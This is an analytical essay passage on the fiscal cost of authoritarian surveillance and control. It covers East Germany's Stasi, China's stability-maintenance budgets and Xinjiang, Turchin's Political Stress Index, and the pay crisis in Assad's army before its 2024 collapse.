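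Evaluation staff condensed this material for the party leadership. After the uprising of 17 June 1953, which had taken the Stasi completely by surprise, they reported on almost everything. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a collection of essays by historians, their reports covered train accidents, burning barns, pub fights and jokes about the party leader, Walter Ulbricht.

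Bürgerkomitee Dresden (1992), a citizens' committee that analysed the Stasi's Dresden office, found that a case officer usually had 15 to 30 informants and kept files on suspects as well. An officer who met each of 20 informants every three weeks would have had almost seven meetings a week. If each meeting took four hours, including travel and paperwork, that would have been about 27 hours of work.

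The national average seems to have been lower. Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a periodical about the Stasi's past, lists about 12,000 case officers and 109,281 informants for 1988, or about nine informants per officer. A captain with ten years' service who ran informants earned up to 2,242 marks a month. With nine informants, his pay came to as much as 250 marks a month for each one. That was about a fifth of the average wage in state industry, and it excludes the cost of typists, clerks and the building they worked in.

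### Staff and informants

The Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, according to the historian Jens Gieseke's volume on its personnel in the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. That was about one for every 180 inhabitants, close to the ratio in Greitens's figures. The Soviet KGB had about one for every 600. The table divides the 1989 total according to the share of staff in each type of work in the mid-1980s.

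| Work | Share of staff | People |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 8.9% | 8,100 |
| Case-working officers | 15.0% | 13,700 |
| Passport control and searches for wanted people | 5.6% | 5,100 |
| Other operational, technical and military work | 21.5% | 19,600 |
| Guards | 22.0% | 20,000 |
| Typing, supplies and other administration | 21.6% | 19,700 |
| Medical care, personnel, training and political education | 5.4% | 4,900 |

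The first four rows make up the 51 percent of staff who did operational work in the broad sense. According to the Bundesarchiv teaching notes, about a third of staff had no operational duties, rather than half, but no exact figures exist. By either estimate, the Stasi employed several people for each officer who handled cases.

Few of the Stasi's paid staff dealt with organised opposition. Main Department XX, which was responsible for the churches, culture and the "political underground", had 461 staff in autumn 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection of documents. Together with its counterparts in the districts, it had almost 1,500, under 2 percent of the whole ministry. This excludes officers in the county offices, who covered everything in their area, but Gieseke agrees that only a small part of the staff worked on known opponents by then. More and more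 staff worked on mass surveillance of everyone else and the bureaucracy it needed.

The Stasi's staff grew by 122.9 percent between 1968 and 1982, or nearly 6 percent a year, while the population shrank slightly. It grew fastest during détente, when relations with the West were improving and the regime faced no obvious threat. East Germany's 1972 treaty with West Germany brought in diplomats, journalists and many more visitors, and the Stasi wanted to watch them and anyone who met them. Its counter-espionage department in Berlin grew from 256 people to 988.

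This seems to support Tainter only in part. A society with more outside contacts needed more watchers, but the fast growth began in 1968, before most of those contacts existed, and Gieseke is cautious about its causes. Internal planning seems to have mattered too. From 1965 each unit drew up a staffing programme with generous numbers of new posts. The department that managed personnel grew fivefold, while Main Department XX grew by only 78 percent. Some of the growth may therefore have come from the bureaucratic self-interest that Parkinson described, although a ministry that vets every employee and their relatives needs a large personnel department.

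The number of informants is less certain. National totals survive only for 1983 to 1985 and 1988, so archivists extrapolate the other years from the complete records of a few districts. They estimate 10,000 to 15,000 informants in the early 1950s, about 108,000 in 1962, more than 200,000 at the peak in 1975–77, and about 180,000 in 1989, or roughly one for every 90 inhabitants.

Most of the gap between 180,000 and the 109,281 informants reported in Zwie-Gespräch comes from different definitions of "informant". The smaller count leaves out "societal collaborators", known supporters of the state who also secretly helped the Stasi and made up about 19 percent of informants. Another 19 percent provided logistics, such as rooms for secret meetings. Subtracting both groups from 180,000 leaves about 112,000.

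The number of informants fell after 1977 because the Stasi dropped those who produced little. Its full-time staff kept growing for another ten years, so it had more staff for each informant. This may have improved its information, but nobody has a measure of that.

### What the Stasi cost

East Germany spent 3,562 million marks on state security in 1989, according to the Statistisches Bundesamt's *Einnahmen und Ausgaben des Staatshaushalts 1970 bis 1989* (1994), which rearranged the country's accounts to match West German categories. This was 1.3 percent of all state spending and about 39,000 marks for each full-time Stasi employee, nearly three times the average annual wage in state industry.

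The 1.3 percent figure makes the Stasi look cheaper than it was, because the East German budget also covered much of the economy. Without the 133 billion marks that went to state enterprises, the share rises to 2.5 percent. Even so, price subsidies on goods cost 33.9 billion marks in the same year, more than nine times as much as the Stasi. In Wintrobe's terms, the regime spent much more on loyalty than on its secret police.

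No series exists for the Stasi alone. Before 1989 the accounts combine it with border security and the interior ministry.

| Border, interior and state security | 1980 | 1985 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million marks | 3,695 | 5,046 | 6,009 |
| Share of all state spending | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Share without state enterprises | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Spending rose by 63 percent in eight years, but its share of the whole budget stayed about the same, and its share of the budget excluding state enterprises rose slightly. The burden was therefore growing slowly if at all, although the figures may be incomplete. In 1989 the same three items jumped to 8.11 billion marks while defence spending fell by 3.4 billion, which suggests that the military budget had been covering some of the security costs.

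### The freeze of 1983

On 25 January 1983 Mielke cancelled the new posts planned for the next three years and ordered that staff numbers should not, as a rule, exceed their level at the end of February. Units could still ask for more people if they had new tasks that existing staff could not manage.

He explained his reasons a few days later. The economy was under strain, and cuts in the ministry's planned funds would affect pay, bonuses, offices and flats. There would also be fewer recruits, because people born in the years of low birth rates were reaching working age. He added that a large staff was itself a security risk.

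The order had little immediate effect, though annual staff growth fell from about 4 percent to under 2 percent. In July 1986 the ministry's leaders set up a commission to look for savings, and in 1987 the number of staff stopped rising. Meanwhile, recruitment was becoming harder. Over half of new recruits already came from officials' families, and in the 1980s even young people from these families were less willing to give up all contact with the West.

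Nobody outside the ministry could easily have forced it to economise sooner. The Stasi drew up its own plans within general targets, and the State Planning Commission had to give its requests priority. The defence ministry combined the Stasi's staffing needs with its own before passing them on, so the planners saw only one total. In February 1989, with the country deep in debt, the head of the commission asked Mielke for the Stasi's total staff and wage figures. After Mielke intervened, two senior party secretaries declared the request void. Erich Honecker, who led the party from 1971, later said Mielke had told him the Stasi had 35,000 employees. Gieseke finds this hard to believe, because the two men probably discussed the ministry's resources.

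The hiring freeze is good evidence that shortages of money and people limited the Stasi's growth. It is much weaker evidence of diminishing returns, because even an efficient police force has to stop hiring when the state runs short of money.

### Lost trust

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch looked for harm that no ministry would have recorded. They asked whether places with more informants in the 1980s did worse after reunification. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already distrustful or the local economy was weak.

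Some Stasi district offices relied on informants more heavily than others, so two neighbouring counties with much in common could have quite different numbers of informants simply because they belonged to different districts. The study compared counties on either side of district borders, which removes many of the regional differences that would otherwise distort the result.

A county office might still have recruited more people in response to local trouble. The economists therefore used the district's general level of spying as an instrument, meaning they counted only the part of a county's informant numbers that the district level could predict. Suppose the district levels predict one more informant per 1,000 people on the eastern side of a border, and surveys find that the share of people who trust others is 3 percentage points lower there. The estimated effect is then a drop of 3 percentage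 points for each extra informant per 1,000 people, whatever the two county offices did on their own initiative.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that more spying lowered trust in other people and in institutions, and that this effect lasted long after the Stasi had gone. Spying also lowered incomes and self-employment and raised unemployment. In an earlier version of the study, from 2015, they estimated the economic effects from changes within counties over time, and also found greater population losses and fewer patents in the 1990s and 2000s. Lost trust could plausibly explain part of these economic effects, since people who expect betrayal have reason to avoid business partners and lenders they don't know.

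The instrument is valid only if the districts differed in no relevant way except their level of spying. If district leaderships that wanted more informants also treated private businesses more harshly, for instance, some of the damage would have come from that treatment. The study also compares heavier spying with lighter spying, because the Stasi operated in every county, and it measures losses after 1990, which the party did not bear. Distrust probably did some harm before then too, but how much is unknown. Xu's survey experiment in China suggests that cameras and software might do less of this kind of damage than informants do.

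### What brought the regime down

The Stasi knew about the discontent of 1989. Late in 1988 its leaders told the district offices to report on "political underground activity", and they had the results by May 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. In June Mielke's deputy, Rudi Mittig, briefed department heads on opposition groups and on the growing criticism of political conditions. At the end of August Mielke asked one of his generals whether another 17 June was about to break out.

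The Stasi knew about the discontent but misunderstood it. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the ministry neither predicted the revolution adequately nor suppressed it. Its officers shared the party's ideology, gave the leadership a distorted picture of society, and still believed during the revolution that presenting party policy more vigorously would win people back. More informants would not have corrected this, because the officers misinterpreted the reports they received.

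Better analysis could not have repaired the economy either. Honecker had offered people rising living standards in return for obedience, and by the 1980s the state was borrowing from the West to provide them. East German industry had to spend 2.5 million marks to earn 1 million West German marks from exports in 1981, and 4.2 million by 1988. Walter Süß, who gives these figures in his volume of the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, considers the Stasi's task hopeless as long as the causes of the discontent remained. The Stasi was well informed about the economic plan for 1989 and the planning chief's demands for changes to it.

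East Germany's returns thus fell most clearly in exports, and the Stasi's budget had little to do with it. If the state had closed the Stasi and spent its entire budget of 3,562 million marks on producing exports at the 1988 rate, it would have earned about 850 million West German marks, against a net debt to the West of around 20 billion. This would have helped a little, but the regime would have lost most of its knowledge of its opponents.

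Soviet support mattered more. In 1953 only Soviet tanks saved the regime, and in 1980 Honecker was still urging Moscow to help crush the opposition in Poland. By December 1981 the Soviet leaders were fighting in Afghanistan, subsidising allies they could barely afford and worrying about Western sanctions, so they refused to send troops to Poland. They also cut East Germany's oil deliveries by 2 million tonnes to help pay for aid to the Polish government. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, they kept their forces in East Germany in barracks. The cost of maintaining their whole empire had a good deal to do with this withdrawal of support.

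The regime still had plenty of armed men of its own. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces assembled there let them pass. The Stasi's staff were also heavily armed, but they did not resist the opening of the Berlin Wall or the crowds who occupied their offices. In the Bundesarchiv essay collection, Gieseke attributes this to years of frustration. Officers had been treating opponents less harshly for fear of bad publicity, West Germany kept buying the freedom of political prisoners, and the Stasi could not control how many people applied to leave. Even Mielke now argued for compromises that he had condemned as surrender when Poland's leaders considered them in 1981.

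East Germany's leaders might have stayed in power through the autumn of 1989 if they had been willing to shoot protesters, as China's leaders had done in June, although they would then have faced the country's debts without Western credit or Soviet help. The Stasi's history therefore gives little support to the idea that surveillance had become too expensive to continue. But it does show that one of the densest secret police forces in history fell well short of total control, because the Stasi could find opposition groups but could not stop them once tens of thousands of people had joined.

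## China's stability-maintenance spending since the 2000s

China's leaders kept power in June 1989 by ordering the army to shoot protesters in Beijing, and the Communist Party has since worked hard to stop protests before they grow that large. The Party calls this work stability maintenance (*weiwen*), which means preventing and containing protest, petitions and dissent. Petitions are complaints that people take to higher offices, often in the capital, when local officials ignore them. The budget has no line for stability maintenance, so most writers estimate its cost from the line for "public security".

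### What the official line covers

The public security line pays for the police, courts, prosecutors, justice ministry, anti-smuggling customs officers and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots. In 2022 the police received 57 percent of the money and the People's Armed Police about 10 percent. The line excludes the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, whose budget is secret, and the party commissions that direct the police and courts.

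In March 2011 the government announced plans to spend 624.4 billion yuan on public security and 601.1 billion on defence. The comparison soon became a standard way of suggesting that the party feared its own people more than any foreign army. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because China's official defence budget understates its military spending. ChinaPower (2025), a project of a Washington think tank, cites leading estimates that put real spending 30 to 40 percent higher. By 2022 the official figures were about level, at 1.44 trillion yuan for internal security and, according to the defence publisher Janes, 1.45 trillion for defence.

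China's annual budget report, published each March, understates police spending relative to defence because it itemises only what the central government spends itself, and local governments pay for most policing. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) lists planned spending for 2026 of 258 billion yuan on public security and 1.91 trillion on defence, so defence appears to cost more than seven times as much as policing. Itemised national figures appear later, in final accounts such as the Ministry of Finance's *2022年全国一般公共预算支出决算表* (2023).

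Journalists have often confused central government spending with the national total. *China to spend 'at least' U.S.$25 billion on 'maintaining stability'* (2016) presented 166.8 billion yuan as covering central and local governments, when the national total was at least four times as large. The analysts it quoted rightly suspected that the total was much higher.

### Thirty years of figures

Greitens, the political scientist who compared divided and unified secret police, has also assembled official figures for China's internal security spending from 1992 to 2022. The table gives her figures for 2012, when Xi Jinping became party leader, and for 2022, with shares of GDP added.

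| | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal security spending | 711.2 billion yuan | 1.44 trillion yuan |
| Share of all government spending | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Share of GDP | about 1.3% | about 1.2% |
| Part that local governments spent | 83% | 86% |
| Spending on the police | 361 billion yuan | 832.7 billion yuan |

China's GDP in 2012 was 53.9 trillion yuan, according to the revised official estimate. Science and Technology Daily (2024) gives 126.06 trillion for 2023, after growth of 5.2 percent and almost no inflation, so GDP in 2022 was about 120 trillion.

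Security spending slightly more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, growing by about 7 percent a year before inflation, but its share of the government budget did not rise and its share of the economy fell slightly. Wages can explain the whole increase. Average pay in China's urban state sector and larger companies rose by about 140 percent over the same decade, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. If all the security spending had gone to staff on average pay, it would have hired about 17 percent fewer people in 2022 than in 2012. This looks much more like Baumol's cost disease than Tainter's diminishing returns, although the figures don't measure how much control each officer achieved.

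Public security spending rose quickly until 2018, stayed just under 1.4 trillion yuan until 2021 and then started rising again. A reorganisation of the People's Armed Police explains part of the plateau. In 2017 and 2018 the party put the force under the sole command of the military leadership and moved several of its units elsewhere. Border guards went to the police ministry, so their cost stayed in the public security budget line. Firefighters and forest units went to a new Ministry of Emergency Management, whose spending that line excludes.

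Official spending on the People's Armed Police fell from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019, but the table with these figures also lists 2019 spending as 118.7 percent of the previous year's. Both can be true only if the ministry recalculated the 2018 figure as about 104 billion, after removing roughly 100 billion for units that had left the force. Spending on the remaining units was therefore probably still growing. CEIC's *China Final Account*, a commercial database of official statistics, shows that the force's budget rose to 156.2 billion in 2023.

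The new ministry's spending would offset only about half of the 2019 drop, or some 40 billion yuan. That is 3 percent of the internal security total, too little to explain three years without growth. The ministry's spending matters more for the comparison with 2012, when the security budget still included those firefighters. Adding the ministry's 68.5 billion yuan for 2022 would raise security's share of government spending from 5.5 to about 5.8 percent, so the share may have risen slightly instead of falling. But the ministry also took over work that had never been in the security budget, so 5.8 percent is probably too high.

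### Central spending from 2023 to 2026

Chinascope's *Growth in Beijing's “Stability Maintenance” Spending Decelerates* (2024) overstates central spending for 2023 and 2024 about tenfold, apparently because of an error in converting Chinese units. The table corrects these figures and adds the finance ministry's figures for 2025 and 2026.

| | Central government spending on public security | Basis |
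|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 209.0 billion yuan | apparently planned |
| 2024 | 227.7 billion yuan | planned |
| 2025 | 243.8 billion yuan | actual |
| 2026 | 258.3 billion yuan | planned, up 5.9% |

Chinascope describes the 2024 plan as an increase of only 1.4 percent. That implies actual spending of about 224 billion yuan in 2023, well above the planned 209 billion in the table, so part of the apparent jump from 2023 to 2024 comes from comparing the two years' plans. Public security accounts for 5.7 percent of the central government's own spending in both 2025 and 2026.

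These figures leave a wide range for the national total. If local governments spent no more on security in 2025 than in 2022, the total was about 1.48 trillion yuan, or 5.2 percent of all government spending. If they kept their 86 percent share of security spending, it was about 1.74 trillion, or 6.1 percent. *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, puts all budget spending in 2025 at 20.5 percent of GDP, so security would have cost between 1.06 and 1.24 percent of GDP. The 2022 figure was about 1.20 percent, so even the higher estimate would be only a slight rise.

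Security's share of the budget could rise faster than its share of the economy because the budget has almost stopped growing. General public spending rose by 1 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue maintains steady growth on higher tax receipts* (2026), although the government had planned 4.4 percent for the year. If security spending grows as planned, it will outpace most other items.

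### Who pays

Local governments' security spending rose from about 590 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.24 trillion in 2022, an increase of 110 percent, while the central government's rose by roughly two-thirds. Central transfers covered about 42 percent of all local government spending in 2025, but they may not keep up with the demands of maintaining order. From 2003, Beijing gave poorer counties extra funds for this purpose, and officials there still complained that they had to cover much of the cost themselves.

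Spending per person is also highest where the party is most worried. In 2012, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent on average 2.8 times as much per person on internal security as the other provinces. By 2022 they spent more than three times as much, or about 1,840 yuan more per person a year.

Some police forces fill gaps in their budgets with fines and confiscations. Officers have gone to other provinces to seize companies' assets, a practice people in China call "distant-water fishing". In spring 2025 the national prosecutors' office launched a campaign against law enforcement for profit. These methods save the treasury money, but businesses bear the cost and have good reason to resent it.

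Nobody publishes a total for police fines. CEIC's series for all penalty income, which includes fines by courts and regulators, rose from 84 billion yuan in 2007 to 428 billion in 2022, then fell to 394 billion in 2023. Government revenue roughly quadrupled between 2007 and 2022, so penalties grew somewhat faster. Yunyang, a county in Chongqing, illustrates the pressure on local budgets. The Yunyang County Finance Bureau's *云阳县2025年财政预算执行情况和2026年财政预算的报告* (2026) records a 19.8 percent fall in tax revenue in 2025, while non-tax revenue doubled to almost three times the amount of tax. The county was short of tax revenue, but its police were not necessarily using fines to raise money, because non-tax revenue also includes fees and asset sales.

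### Paying protesters

In 2010 a group of sociologists at Tsinghua University, including Sun Liping, argued that China was in a vicious circle in which more stability maintenance led to more instability. Officials treated ordinary disputes over wages or land as threats to order and blocked lawful ways of pressing a claim, so people found they had to cause a disturbance to get attention. The sociologists wanted the state to let groups bargain openly over their interests, through institutions that could settle disputes before they became protests.

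In *The Rising Cost of Stability* (2013), the political scientist Xi Chen argued that the Chinese Communist Party had been fairly successful at containing protest, but at a growing cost, because local officials under pressure from above had to keep combining concessions with force.

The way the party judged local officials put them under pressure to avoid protests. Under a rule known as the "one-vote veto", a serious protest could cancel out everything else an official had achieved that year. It was therefore safer for a mayor facing a crowd of unpaid workers before an important meeting in Beijing to pay them, whether or not their claim was sound.

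Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang studied such bargaining for *The Power of Instability* (2013) through fieldwork with grassroots officials in Beijing and Shenzhen. Officials paid protesters in cash, steered others into slow legal procedures and did favours for local people who might otherwise lead protests. Protesters learned that they would get nothing without causing a disturbance, and that bigger disturbances brought bigger settlements. Each payment ended one protest but also showed people with similar grievances that protesting worked.

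How far this raises costs depends on how many new protests each payment encourages. Suppose a county would have 100 protests a year if it never paid anyone, and it settles each protest for 50,000 yuan. If every two settlements lead to one extra protest the next year, the number rises to 150, then 175, and levels off at 200, which costs 10 million yuan a year. If every ten settlements lead to nine extra protests, it levels off at 1,000 protests and 50 million yuan a year. The number grows without limit only if each settlement leads to at least one more protest, so the vicious circle can level off at a cost the county can afford.

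Officials can also weaken the cycle of protest and payment. In 2013 the central government stopped ranking provinces by how many of their petitioners reached Beijing, which gave local leaders less reason to buy off petitioners. Officials can also arrest organisers while paying the other protesters, which makes leading a protest riskier than joining one.

The evidence on protest numbers is thin. The police ministry counted 87,000 "mass incidents" in 2005 and then stopped publishing the figure, and Sun estimated 180,000 for 2010. An increase of that size fits the theory, but local governments' seizure of a great deal of farmland for development during the decade could also explain it. Lee and Zhang also saw a benefit to the regime, because protesters who are haggling over compensation are not challenging the party's right to rule. The payments may therefore be quite a cheap way of keeping protest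 out of politics.

### Costs outside the security budget

Security's share of the budget stayed flat between 2012 and 2022, which is the best evidence against the claim that stability maintenance creates a limitless need for more of itself. If each yuan spent had created a need for more than another yuan, security should have crowded out other spending. But budgets were growing quickly in those years, so a flat share still allowed security spending to double. A county whose revenue has stopped growing would have to cut something else to pay for the same increase.

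Critics of this reply can point out that other bodies bear much of the cost. A labour bureau or the employer may pay a settlement to unpaid workers, and a township may use its general funds to bring petitioners home from Beijing. Since 2025 schools have also had to plan for "social security emergencies", a category that includes protests. Health budgets largely paid for the zero-covid controls that gave the authorities power over people's movements.

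Unrecorded costs change the trend only if they grew faster than the recorded ones. For security's true share of government spending to have risen from 5.6 percent in 2012 to 7 percent in 2022, other bodies would have had to take on nearly 400 billion yuan of new security costs, almost six times the emergency ministry's budget. That is possible, since nobody has added up these costs, but small items such as school emergency plans would not be enough. The finance ministry earmarked a larger sum in 2025, 800 billion yuan of special treasury bonds for "major national strategies and security capacity-building", but most such money seems to have gone to railways, highways and airports, and "security" in these documents can also mean food or energy supplies.

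Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024) helps show what the budget misses. Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on the party's organisation and its people, and that cameras and databases make those people more effective without replacing them. He estimates that the specialised political police number only 60,000 to 100,000, or one for every 14,000 to 24,000 inhabitants. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 East Germans.

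China needs few dedicated surveillance staff because it spreads the work across many institutions. Neighbourhood police keep lists of people to watch, universities report on students, and state companies report on their staff. From figures that some local governments disclosed, Pei estimates that between 0.73 and 1.1 percent of the population serve as informants, perhaps 15 million people. The upper figure matches East Germany's one informant for every 90 inhabitants. The resemblance may be partly accidental, because Pei thinks many of these informants provide little information, and local governments may define "informant" more loosely than the Stasi did.

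This arrangement costs the security budget little because most of the people involved are paid by another employer or get only small rewards, but it still takes up their time. If 15 million informants each gave one hour a week, they would contribute as much time as about 375,000 full-time employees. Xu found in a county study that police databases raised security spending, which suggests that technology has so far added more of this labour than it has saved.

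### Xinjiang after 2016

The party has come closest to total control of a large population in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, after running Tibet. Within about a year the authorities had advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs. They built thousands of small police stations close together, put checkpoints and cameras across the cities, and detained perhaps a million people or more in camps.

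Adrian Zenz, a German anthropologist who studies Chinese budget documents, calculated that Xinjiang's security spending rose 93 percent, from 30 billion yuan in 2016 to 58 billion in 2017. He also found that spending on security-related construction rose by nearly 20 billion yuan. Some of that construction may have been budgeted outside the security line, but buildings clearly accounted for much of the increase.

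Xinjiang's security system appears to have been expensive to build and to remain expensive to run, though probably less so than at its peak. Spending probably didn't fall back to about its old level when construction ended, because the new staff still had to be paid. If 100,000 new staff cost 60,000 yuan each per year, they would add 6 billion yuan to annual spending, or about a fifth of the 2017 increase, before food for detainees or camera repairs. Greitens finds that security spending in Xinjiang was still high in 2022, both per person and relative to the region's economy. However, her figures for the gap with other provinces combine Xinjiang with Beijing and Tibet, so they could hide a partial fall after the construction boom.

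Even these figures leave out a large amount of labour. By 2018 the authorities were sending more than a million officials and state employees to stay with mostly Muslim families, question them and report on their opinions. Human Rights Watch found that the visits took at least five days every two months. A million visitors on that schedule would work 30 million days a year, the equivalent of 120,000 full-time jobs. That is more than all the security posts advertised in Chen's first year, and the visitors' usual employers kept paying them. The camps also took many working adults away from farms and businesses, a loss that does not appear in any security budget.

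Xinjiang could not have paid for this alone. The Xinjiang Finance Department's *关于2025年自治区本级决算（草案）的报告* (2026) shows that the regional government raised 82 billion yuan itself in 2025 and received 399 billion in central subsidies. The rest of the country can support Xinjiang because its population of about 26 million is less than 2 percent of China's.

Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent an average of roughly 2,700 yuan a person on internal security in 2022. If local governments had spent that much on all 1.41 billion people in China, they would have spent about 3.8 trillion yuan, around 3 percent of GDP and between 14 and 15 percent of all government spending. Bulgaria spent nearly as large a share of its GDP on public order in 2015, so the direct cost alone would not make this impossible. But China would find it harder to raise the money in 2026 than a decade ago. MERICS (2026), a research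 institute in Berlin, reports that the government's interest payments rose by 22 percent in the first two months of the year, and there is no richer region to subsidise the whole country.

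## Fiscal strain and the breakdown of states

Interest payments can leave a government less money for police even when policing costs no more than before. A fall in revenue can also strain the budget. If a government spends $8 billion of its $100 billion revenue on security and revenue then halves, the same spending takes up 16 percent of revenue instead of 8. Structural-demographic theory tries to explain when such a shortage will bring down a state.

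### Hardship, rival elites and an empty treasury

The sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in his 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, and Peter Turchin, who trained as a biologist, later turned much of it into equations. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds over decades. Historians can measure it, but nobody can predict the trigger, such as the fruit seller's self-immolation that set off the Tunisian uprising.

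The pressure usually starts with population growth. When there are more workers than jobs or land, wages fall behind the rest of the economy and young people move to the cities, where it is easier to organise. Cheap labour also makes landowners and employers richer, so more families can educate their children for high office, but the number of offices grows slowly or not at all. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Those who miss out on office have education, money and a grievance, and they can lead a revolt.

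A state with a growing population has more people to govern and a larger army to feed. Poor people cannot pay more tax and rich people resist paying it, so spending exceeds revenue. The government then pays its soldiers late, lets its granaries run down and loses the public's trust. When a revolt comes, it can neither buy off the rebels nor rely on its troops.

*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) traces most of these steps. China's population grew from 125 million in 1700 to more than 400 million in 1850, with little new farmland after the 1760s. The number of candidates sitting the metropolitan examination for senior posts rose from 2,500 in 1691 to 6,000 in 1850, while the pass rate fell from 6.2 to 3.5 percent. The government eased its deficit by selling more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850,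 but this created even more people who expected a post. Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the civil examinations four times, led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which over 20 million people died.

### The Political Stress Index

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, combines the three pressures in a Political Stress Index, Ψ:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilisation potential, EMP is elite mobilisation potential and SFD is state fiscal distress. Turchin defines them as follows:

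MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

SFD = (Y/G) × D

In the first formula, w is workers' wages divided by GDP per head, N_urb/N is the share of the population living in cities, and A is the share aged 20 to 29. In the second, ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the size of the elite, and s is the number of government jobs per inhabitant, so E/(sN) is the number of elite members per government job. In the third, Y is state debt, G is GDP, and D measures public distrust of the state.

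The table applies the formulas to an invented country at two dates.

| | Year 1 | Year 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages relative to GDP per head | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Share living in cities | 40% | 60% | |
| Share aged 20–29 | 15% | 20% | |
| **Mass mobilisation potential** | 0.075 | 0.24 | × 3.2 |
| Elite income relative to GDP per head | 8 | 6 | |
| Elite members per government job | 1 | 2 | |
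| **Elite mobilisation potential** | 0.125 | 0.333 | × 2.7 |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 30% | 90% | |
| Share who distrust the state | 40% | 60% | |
| **State fiscal distress** | 0.12 | 0.54 | × 4.5 |

If the index starts at 1 in the first year, it reaches about 38 in year 40. If only the state's finances and reputation had worsened, it would have risen to 4.5. If hardship and elite competition had worsened first, it would already have stood at 8.5, and the same fiscal crisis would have added 30 points instead of 3.5. Because the index multiplies its three factors, fiscal distress raises it most when the other two are high. If the factors were added instead, a given rise in fiscal distress would always raise the index by the same amount.

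However, the fiscal crisis raises the index by the same proportion in both situations, multiplying it by 4.5. The crisis is more dangerous in the strained country only if the risk of breakdown depends on the absolute level of the index, for example if states tend to fail once it passes 20. Turchin uses the index only to follow relative changes and gives no such threshold.

Multiplying the terms also means that a state with no debt scores zero for political stress, however hungry its people are. Ceaușescu had paid off nearly all of Romania's foreign debt by the spring of 1989, largely by making Romanians go without food and heating, and he fell that December. A measure based on foreign debt would have put fiscal distress, and therefore political stress, close to zero just before the revolution.

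### What empties the treasury

Money troubles and disorder can be connected in two ways. The cost of keeping order may drain the treasury, as Tainter's theory of rising complexity would suggest. Or wars, debts and a failing economy may drain it, leaving the state unable to pay for order it could once afford.

Each claim fits part of the Qing dynasty's history. Its finances were mostly in surplus from 1681 until 1840, but suppressing the White Lotus rebellion around 1800 cost some 53 million taels (a tael was about 37 grams of silver) and nearly wiped out the reserves. Suppressing the Taiping rebellion cost more than 290 million. This money was spent on keeping order, but it paid for armies in a civil war. Everyday administration cost about the same as before, so there is little sign of the steadily growing apparatus that Tainter describes.

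In the Qing dynasty's last decades, more of the fiscal strain came from abroad. The government paid for lost wars, a modern fleet and indemnities to foreign powers. The indemnity after the Boxer Rebellion came to 450 million taels before interest. The dynasty fell in 1911–12, after taking on these expenses and almost half a century after the Taiping Rebellion ended.

Other cases mostly support the second claim. The debts that forced the French king to summon the Estates-General in 1789 came largely from foreign wars. East Germany's debts came from imports that its industry could not pay for. The Chinese county of Yunyang ran short of money because its tax revenue fell. The effects described by the two claims can also reinforce each other, since a state that cannot pay its troops will face longer revolts, which cost more to put down.

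If the second claim is right, a lack of revenue can limit a state's control, but the limit does not necessarily tighten as society becomes more complex. It depends on harvests, oil prices, wars and lenders, and it can loosen again.

### Syria, December 2024

The political scientist Eva Bellin argued in 2004 that strong security forces kept Middle Eastern autocracies in power. Geopolitical Monitor's *End of the Assad Regime* lists fiscal health among the signs of that strength, and Bashar al-Assad's Syria was very weak on this measure. The World Bank (2025) reports that its real GDP fell by nearly 53 percent between 2010 and 2022.

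For *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, Reuters interviewed Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript who earned the equivalent of $40 a month. He sometimes spent all of it on food, because thieves had often stolen from the rations before they reached his outpost near the rebel-held city of Idlib. The outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, partly because others had bribed officers to let them go. Some officers sent men home and kept their salaries. The payroll therefore listed more soldiers than were serving, and part of any pay rise would have gone to officers who were collecting absent soldiers' salaries.

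The government kept raising pay, but prices rose too. It roughly doubled military salaries in 2021, when inflation passed 100 percent. A 50 percent raise for all state employees in February 2024 was the tenth general increase since 2011, according to The Media Line's *Bashar Assad Orders 50% Wage Increase for Syrians*. On 4 December 2024, a week after rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked, Assad raised soldiers' pay by another 50 percent. The New Arab's *Assad raises army salaries as rebels call on Alawis to defect* (2024) notes that the decree excluded conscripts, so men like Khouli would have received nothing. Hama fell on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December.

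Paying Syria's army properly would have been expensive but perhaps possible. The army had about 130,000 personnel in 2020. Paying each of them $300 a month would have cost $468 million a year, or 2.2 percent of the country's estimated 2024 GDP of $21.4 billion. If the government collected a tenth of GDP in revenue, these salaries would have taken more than a fifth of that revenue.

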